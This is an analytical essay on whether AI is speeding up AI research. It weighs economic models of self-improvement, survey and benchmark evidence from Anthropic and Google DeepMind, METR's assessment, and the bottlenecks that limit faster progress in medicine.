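Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition using estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate its response to efficiency at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. The response of effort to capability must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15% more research effort per index point. One point is roughly the difference between Claude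 Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

No one has measured this response directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. The two are 16 points apart. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, while Anthropic staff later reported getting four times as much done. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

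$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%.

Even 9% per point is generous, because staff probably overestimated their gain and a gain in their own work doesn't provide more experiments. Applying Kwa's weight of 0.55 for labour lowers the figure to about 5%. If the true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the figure is 4% even before that weighting.

But a different estimate of past progress could reverse the conclusion. The highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic progress across all of model development is tenfold a year. That rate would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the generous 9% would exceed. Conversely, if companies' heavy use of coding agents means that effort now grows faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The feedback was probably too weak in mid-2026 to sustain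 acceleration, but a better measurement of any one of these quantities could change this conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which they take as a sign that the feedback is strengthening.

Feedback below the threshold still adds to growth if people and chips keep increasing. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If the feedback stayed at that strength, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as without it, even if training compute stayed the same. Growth would remain exponential at this faster rate because each improvement keeps adding to the effort.

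Faster growth can't last if humans must do a fixed share of the research. If each point of AI capability raises research effort by 9%, effort would grow tenfold after a gain of about 26 points. If ten is the cap, further gains in capability don't increase effort, and growth returns to its old rate. Feedback affects how soon research reaches the cap, but it can't produce more years of progress than the compression formula gives, because that formula already assumes the full boost from the first day.

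### Growth spurts

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect spurts because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. As in Amdahl's law, the total can't fall below the 50 units used by the process that AI can't improve.

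A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. Kernels, for example, are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already run at half the highest possible speed, research can at most make them twice as fast.

The easiest gains will probably come where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. Finding a better basic design for models is harder, because testing one properly takes training runs that use a lot of it. Progress may also come mainly in narrow skills that help AI research but do little for the rest of the economy.

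Some evidence suggests that agents use up the easy gains quickly. In a METR test, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have already worked to make faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results come from a single run, so stronger models or better instructions might do much more.

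A spurt could also run into a shortage of chips. Much of the past progress in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company has more compute. Their own counterargument is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew that more chips were coming. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on small runs.

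### Models with no people in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of this feedback to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many fields of research. In their model, progress in one field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other fields, output becomes infinite within six years.

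This result is compatible with the weak feedback that Cunningham and colleagues find, because their calibration describes AI research in mid-2026, when people still did part of it, while the simulation starts after AI has taken over all software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, which is an extreme case of a rising cap.

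Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the software research. They use $r$ for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, it is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and together they take no more than eight months, however many there are.

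The value $r$ measures the same thing as the return to research in the condition above. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and only the return matters. In the human-bounded loop of 2026, those two factors multiply to about 0.6 even on the generous reading. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the work that people still do.

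Eth and Davidson's evidence on $r$ is inconclusive. Past data give 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. But the supply of chips was growing throughout, and they estimate that $r$ would be 0.5 to 2 without that growth. They give a 30–60% chance of a runaway with fixed hardware if nobody deliberately slows it.

Progress that eventually fizzles can still look like an explosion at first. In one example, $r$ is 0.9 and software initially doubles every three days. The first year would bring roughly five years of progress at the pace of early 2025, the second year about one and a half, and the third about one. A capped boost follows much the same pattern, with most of the gain in the first year or two.

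Acceleration eventually ends even if nothing caps it from the start. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare it with the growth of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. They expect AI progress to follow an S-curve too, speeding up until it nears a physical limit. They put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, rising to about 90% if AI also designs the chips and robots build them. These estimates exclude regulation and other human bottlenecks.

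The speed of AI research does not show whether that research is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes the remaining problems. If this ratio is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. In the basic model, more staff and chips speed up progress without changing the ratio, so research can be fast even when the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

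In Burtsev's model, people can stay in a self-amplifying loop if they check the AI's contributions and use them efficiently. But the time between generations limits how fast the loop amplifies improvements. If an improvement's effect grows by a factor of 1.5 with each generation, and generations are six months apart, the effect can double about every ten months at best, however much a company spends on research.

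Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published results and tools. Neither would amplify its own progress alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss amplification across the industry.

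## What has been measured inside AI companies

How close AI research is to the limit set by people depends on how much faster researchers now work. AI companies have plenty of data on code and finished tasks, but much less on how these affect the pace of model improvement. Measurements that track actual progress more closely tend to show smaller speedups. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

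### Tasks and lines of code

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026. Their misjudgement still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how fast they work.

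METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably gained the most from AI, so losing them would make it look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. It is also unclear how much time each task takes when a developer runs three agents at once.

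Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Better data will be hard to get, because as people rely more on AI, fewer are willing to work without it in a comparison group.

Companies can count output instead. Kwa notes that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the next quarter. It later reached eight times the earlier level, a figure that Anthropic says overstates the productivity gain.

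One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, eight times as many lines do only about 4.4 times as much. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times its old level, so most of the later rise must have another cause.

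Some of the extra code may also be of little use. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate project diagrams and web interfaces that they would never have written by hand, and this code adds to the line count. If AI makes such a task 25 times faster, it can be worth doing even when its value per hour of manual work is only 4% of that of an engineer's usual code.

The eightfold figure is still some evidence about bottlenecks. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, and therefore their code. Anthropic's staff wrote far more than that. Kwa calculates that if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research were 0.3, an eightfold increase would require coding to be about 114 times faster and take up just 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa finds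 that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

If the same were true of human judgement and AI labour in general, it would rule out some of the lowest ceilings on the researcher speedup. But this assumes that the extra code contributes to research. If it doesn't, it isn't evidence that code can replace thinking.

### Asking the researchers

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 staff how much more they got done with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company published the result in April with its Claude Mythos Preview model. It said it took the figure seriously, but that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two, mostly through engineering rather than research judgement.

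Other surveys gave quite different answers. METR's May 2026 survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times for a wide range of engineers and researchers. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in October, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on Slack about the company's most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

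Better models may explain some of the rise from 4 to 12, but respondents may also have been answering different questions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of "four times as productive". One is the researcher speedup, where AI is as useful as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Another is that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less. A third is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker still, because without AI people would have skipped some of that work and done something more valuable.

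METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold. That is still large, but the error could easily be bigger when people judge a whole job instead of a single task.

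### What a fourfold speedup would imply

Redwood Research tested the survey result by calculating how fast AI would be improving if researchers really were working that much faster. It used the same weights as Kwa, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With the same chips for experiments, researchers who worked four times as fast would improve algorithms $4^{0.55} \approx 2.14$ times as fast.

AI progress doesn't come only from better algorithms, however. Redwood Research attributes about a third of it to larger training runs, which keep growing at their old rate however fast the researchers work. The progress speedup is therefore

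$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.14 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.76.$$

That would have been close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dramatic, but the company said at the time that it was well short of doubling. Redwood Research thought a true fourfold speedup was very unlikely and guessed 1.55 times, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Evidence that the fourfold figure was right would have cut the post's median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding from four years to 1.3 years.

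The argument depends heavily on the weights. Redwood Research considers a labour weight from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold researcher speedup makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. At the low end, staff could have been four times as productive with little visible effect on the models.

Anthropic seemed to assume a very weak link between productivity and progress. It estimated that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's formula requires only a 5.3-fold gain, and it would require a fortyfold gain if the labour weight were about 0.25. Anthropic may also have thought that the survey captured a general impression of usefulness, in which case a survey answer of forty would not mean a fortyfold speedup.

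Kwa's calculation also assumed that coding was half of researchers' work and that AI did not help with the other half, and it gave a progress speedup of 1.77. The speedup is smaller after allowing for padding and larger training runs.

| What gets faster | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per person | 8 |
| Code, after allowing for padding | 4.4 |
| Researchers' work as a whole | 2.1 |
| Improvement of algorithms, with the same chips | 1.5 |
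| AI progress, including larger training runs | 1.3 |

At each of the last three steps, something stays at its old pace: first thinking and talking to colleagues, then the supply of chips for experiments, then the growth of training runs. If AI also made the other half of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise only slightly, with progress 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but the company warned in September 2026 that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those increases.

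### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

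The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

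Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the result as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. An AI could get much better at questions with clear answers but only a little better at deciding which question to study.

The confidence interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include or how to combine the tests. An index has to assume how much harder some tasks are than others, which affects how much credit a new model gets for solving the hardest ones. Different assumptions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The newest models also get nearly everything right on many tests,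 which makes further improvement hard to measure.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models fit a lasting change of pace better.

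The comparison period may also exaggerate the speedup, because Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

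METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews support more than one explanation for the speedup. A researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so the 80% is METR's judgement rather than a measurement.

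Taken at face value, it means that AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, so AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Redwood Research's formula, researchers would have to be about 4.2 times as fast to produce that speedup. The fourfold figure from the March survey therefore looks more believable than it did in April, at least for the models of October. But if the overall speedup was 1.4, as in the comparison with all developers, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 and researchers would need to be only twice as fast.

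Cotra argues for a much larger number. For better algorithms alone to double the pace of progress, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten, close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

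The agreement is encouraging but weak, since it depends on an emoji vote and several rough assumptions. Small changes in the starting figure also change the result a lot. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, algorithms have to improve about 1.6 times as fast, which squares to only 2.6.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She suspects that no amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

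Progress had roughly doubled while the research still depended on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, research limited by human bandwidth was not yet close to its maximum speed.

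Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks. It also redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

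METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### A threshold at two

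Anthropic's safety policy gives special importance to a doubling of research speed, and the company's descriptions of its own progress moved closer to that mark during 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

The private version of the same risk report, which METR read, stated the figure with less certainty. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

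METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

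The evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2.03. The share of the speedup attributed to AI under the policy also matters, since if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its own speedup is slightly below two. For a safety decision, the direction of the estimates is more useful than whether they have crossed a particular threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

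### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. The share of code changes that AI made autonomously rose from 7.5% to 11.9%, so people still steered or contributed to about 88% of changes.

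Steering a change may take a person only minutes, so the 88% is not the human share of the work. The rise from 7.5% to 11.9% indicates that agents are becoming more independent, but it does not measure how much time people save on everything else.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reports that he said recursive self-improvement had contributed to the laboratory's recent progress and faster launch schedule.

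The two statements could both be true. A company can launch models more often without making faster progress, by releasing four models with small improvements instead of two with large ones. AI can also contribute a lot to steady progress if it supplies growth in research effort that would otherwise have required more people or chips. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later models in mind, or have used looser language than is usual in a safety report.

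### Why the two companies might differ

Part of the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be noise. If AI made Google's researchers 1.55 times as fast, Redwood Research's formula would put the progress speedup at only about 1.2, which an index could easily miss. Even at Anthropic, where the apparent change was much larger, a year of data left a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A finding of "no significant acceleration" at Google is therefore compatible with a real gain, and the true difference between the companies may be smaller than that between no acceleration and a doubling.

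The companies also used different indexes and baselines. A slow period at Anthropic would exaggerate its later acceleration, and the same may not be true of Google. Google attributed an above-trend model to compute and investment, while METR attributed most of Anthropic's above-trend year to AI. Neither has published enough for an outsider to separate these causes.

New training methods can also speed up progress, even if AI systems do none of the research. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four capability measures it examined. The data fit best when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, had their own trend, two to three times steeper than that of other models. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, so they are a weak explanation for a change that began in October 2025. But METR's comparison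 period starts in March 2024, so it includes older models as well as reasoning models, and the older ones may have lowered the earlier growth rate.

The difference could also be real. If chips for experiments limit progress at one company and researchers' time limits it at another, the same coding agents will help the second company much more. Anthropic's staff may have used AI more heavily or on more important parts of the work. To test these explanations, both companies would have to use the same method to measure what limits their research.

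### Measuring what people still do

A measured researcher speedup puts an upper limit on the human share, meaning the fraction of the original time spent on steps people still do. Under Amdahl's law, if researchers work four times as fast, that share is at most a quarter. The limit is about 65% for Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold speedup and about 8% for the 12-fold speedup in the Slack polls. Even if one of these speedups were exact, the human share could be far below the limit, because agents may still be slow at their part of the work.

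Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more direct measurements of how much research AI does, because benchmark scores may not reflect it. The most useful one for estimating the human share of the work is how researchers spend their time. Companies can evidently collect such data, since OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has a section on it.

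A record of today's working week is not enough to calculate the human share, which is a share of the time the same output would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher's weekly output would have taken 200 hours without AI, and the researcher now spends 30 hours on steps that people always did and another 10 checking agents' work. The human share is 30/200, or 15%, which would cap the speedup at 6.7. Checking brings the researcher's total to 40 hours, so the actual speedup is 200/40, or 5.

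A company that separated these hours could see whether it would gain more from better automatic checking or from giving agents more of the remaining steps. The 200 hours are the hard part to estimate, because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. The company could estimate them by doing a small random sample of its tasks without AI, but those tasks would take longer, and its staff might object, as METR's developers did.

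Chan and colleagues also propose tracking capital's share of spending on AI research, meaning the share that goes to chips and other equipment rather than people. Pay should become a smaller part of the total if AI labour readily replaces researchers, but not if the need for human judgement limits progress. The measure is indirect, because a company that buys chips for a larger training run also raises capital's share without automating anything.

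Measurements of human time need to be paired with measurements of oversight, which is another of Chan and colleagues' concerns. If reviewers who used to spend ten hours a week reading code began approving most of it unread in two hours, recorded human time would fall even though AI had not become any better at the job. Counting the errors that reviewers miss would help distinguish this from real automation.

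Anthropic's list of 378 categories of research work, weighted by staff time, is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement so far. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in the company's automation data and found that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. But the last categories to be automated may be the hardest, which would slow the trend before it reached full automation. If Anthropic published the time and rating for each category and repeated the measurement every few months, outsiders could see which categories remain and whether the human share is still falling.

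## How faster research reaches medicine, industry and the economy

Faster AI progress will change life outside the laboratory only after people turn better models into medicines, products or cheaper services. AI can greatly shorten some of that work but hardly speeds up other parts. The boldest forecasts are about medicine, where the delays are also easy to see.

### The compressed century

The forecast Liang checked against Amdahl's law comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

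The forecast period begins only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such an AI would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and telling people or laboratory robots how to run them. It could probably also do AI research without people. Human bandwidth would therefore stop limiting AI research at roughly the point where the forecast period begins, unless people chose to keep their role. The weaker AI available before then should speed up biology less.

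Amodei borrows an idea from economics to estimate the effect. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help once it has run out of planes. In the same way, the "marginal returns to intelligence" are how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. Amodei names five things that can hold those returns down:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months
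- missing or poor data
- systems too complex to predict, such as human metabolism
- constraints that come from people, such as laws and bureaucracy
- the laws of physics

Only the last limit is absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

The tenfold figure rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Because many such discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI biologists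 could pursue them at once.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, though. We now know that this curiosity proved useful, but a very clever biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of others to choose from and would have needed experiments to learn which ones mattered. Amodei accounts for the need for experiments, which is why he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He doesn't estimate how much harder later discoveries might be. By the compression formula, in a field whose research effort had been growing 4.3% a year, ten times the effort would fit only about 43 years of progress into ten.

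Some readers thought the forecast too cautious. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for five to ten years. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that powerful AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects diminishing returns to intelligence to limit the effect.

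### From progress to cures

Amodei's later statements are bolder. In September 2026 he still attached a condition. According to 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he thought curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. In November, Anthropic showed investors a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?*

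The 2024 essay forecast how much biologists would learn after powerful AI arrived. At a time when Anthropic was selling shares, the video promised the end of four groups of diseases on a timeline that began immediately.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites similar claims by other AI leaders. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cure all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

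### One drug from idea to patient

A drug begins as a molecule that might treat a disease. Researchers test it on cells and animals, then on growing numbers of people, and finally apply to a regulator for approval, as Built In's *AI Drug Development, Explained* describes. Human trials typically last seven years, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The other stages vary a lot, but reasonable round numbers are four years for discovery, one for laboratory and animal tests, and one for the regulator's review.

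| Years spent on | Now | Discovery 10 times faster | Trials twice as fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 |

Making discovery ten times faster brings the drug to patients 3.6 years earlier, which makes the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. Instant discovery would save only another five months. Making the trials twice as fast saves almost as much time as making discovery ten times faster.

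With tenfold faster discovery, a drug conceived in January 2027 would reach patients in mid-2036, shortly before Amodei's decade ends. That assumes the drug works the first time, but a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) puts the industry's failure rate at 90%. MIT Technology Review concludes that curing humanity's ills in less than a decade is impossible. That may be too strong for any single disease, because a drug already in trials could work very well. But most drugs that AI has yet to discover would arrive too late unless trials became much shorter.

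### Many candidates at once

A long trial delays each drug, but it doesn't limit how many drugs companies can test at once. If each candidate has a 10% chance of success, testing ten side by side gives a 65% chance of at least one working drug, and testing thirty gives a 96% chance. Patients would still wait about nine years from the first idea, but they might then receive decades' worth of new treatments at almost the same time.

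This assumes that the candidates fail independently. If all thirty block the same protein and that protein turns out not to cause the disease, they all fail. Companies would then need another round, which couldn't start until the first had finished because the new ideas depend on what the trials revealed. Each round takes 9.4 years, so only one fits in a decade.

Amodei therefore also argues that trials can get shorter. Much of their length, in his view, comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The statistics support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect by the usual standard, a simple trial needs roughly

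$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each of its two groups, where $d$ is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. A weak drug with $d = 0.1$ needs 1,600 patients per group, while one with $d = 0.5$ needs 64.

Testing a drug's safety doesn't take fewer patients when the drug works better. Ruling out a harm that strikes one patient in a thousand takes about 3,000 treated patients without a single case. Time can also limit a trial more than the number of patients does. For example, a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run until enough untreated people fall ill.

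Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, as an example of fast trials. If human trials and review together took one year, a drug could go from idea to patient in 2.4 years, which would allow four rounds of drug development in a decade. But the vaccine trials were faster because the pandemic infected unvaccinated volunteers within months, and most cancers and heart diseases develop far more slowly.

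More trials also need more patients. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that enrolment, rather than science, delays up to 80% of trials. ICON, which runs trials for drug makers, plans to give Claude to 40,200 staff. An investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) fears that AI will mostly help with statistics and regulatory writing, not with recruiting patients at hundreds of hospitals around the world.

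If the number of trials can't grow, AI has to pick better candidates. Doubling the success rate from 10% to 20% would produce twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Pfizer similarly wants to test twice as many promising drugs successfully in late-stage trials, according to Newsroom America. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told MIT Technology Review that AI is helping, though gradually.

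So far there is little sign that AI picks better drug candidates. Primack and Rychlewski describe a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at identifying candidates, but they stall where conventional drugs do, in the mid-stage (Phase II) trials that test whether a drug helps patients. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

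AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows the same gap. When it appeared in 2020, biologists had worked out about 170,000 protein structures by experiment, and they now have over 200 million predictions, according to futureecon and Iyer in *Does AI speed up research?* The predictions changed which experiments biologists choose to run but did not give them a way to predict whether a drug will help a patient.

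This record reflects the AI of several years ago, since any drug now in late trials was conceived well before the models of 2026 existed. Results from newer systems will take years to appear, even if those systems are far better. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) described partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

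### Grants, approvals and reviewers

Much of science involves no clinical trials but still faces delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a 2026 essay on biomedical research, Blekhman lists several: 12 to 18 months from applying for a grant to receiving it, years to recruit participants, months for ethics and safety approvals, and more months for peer review. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

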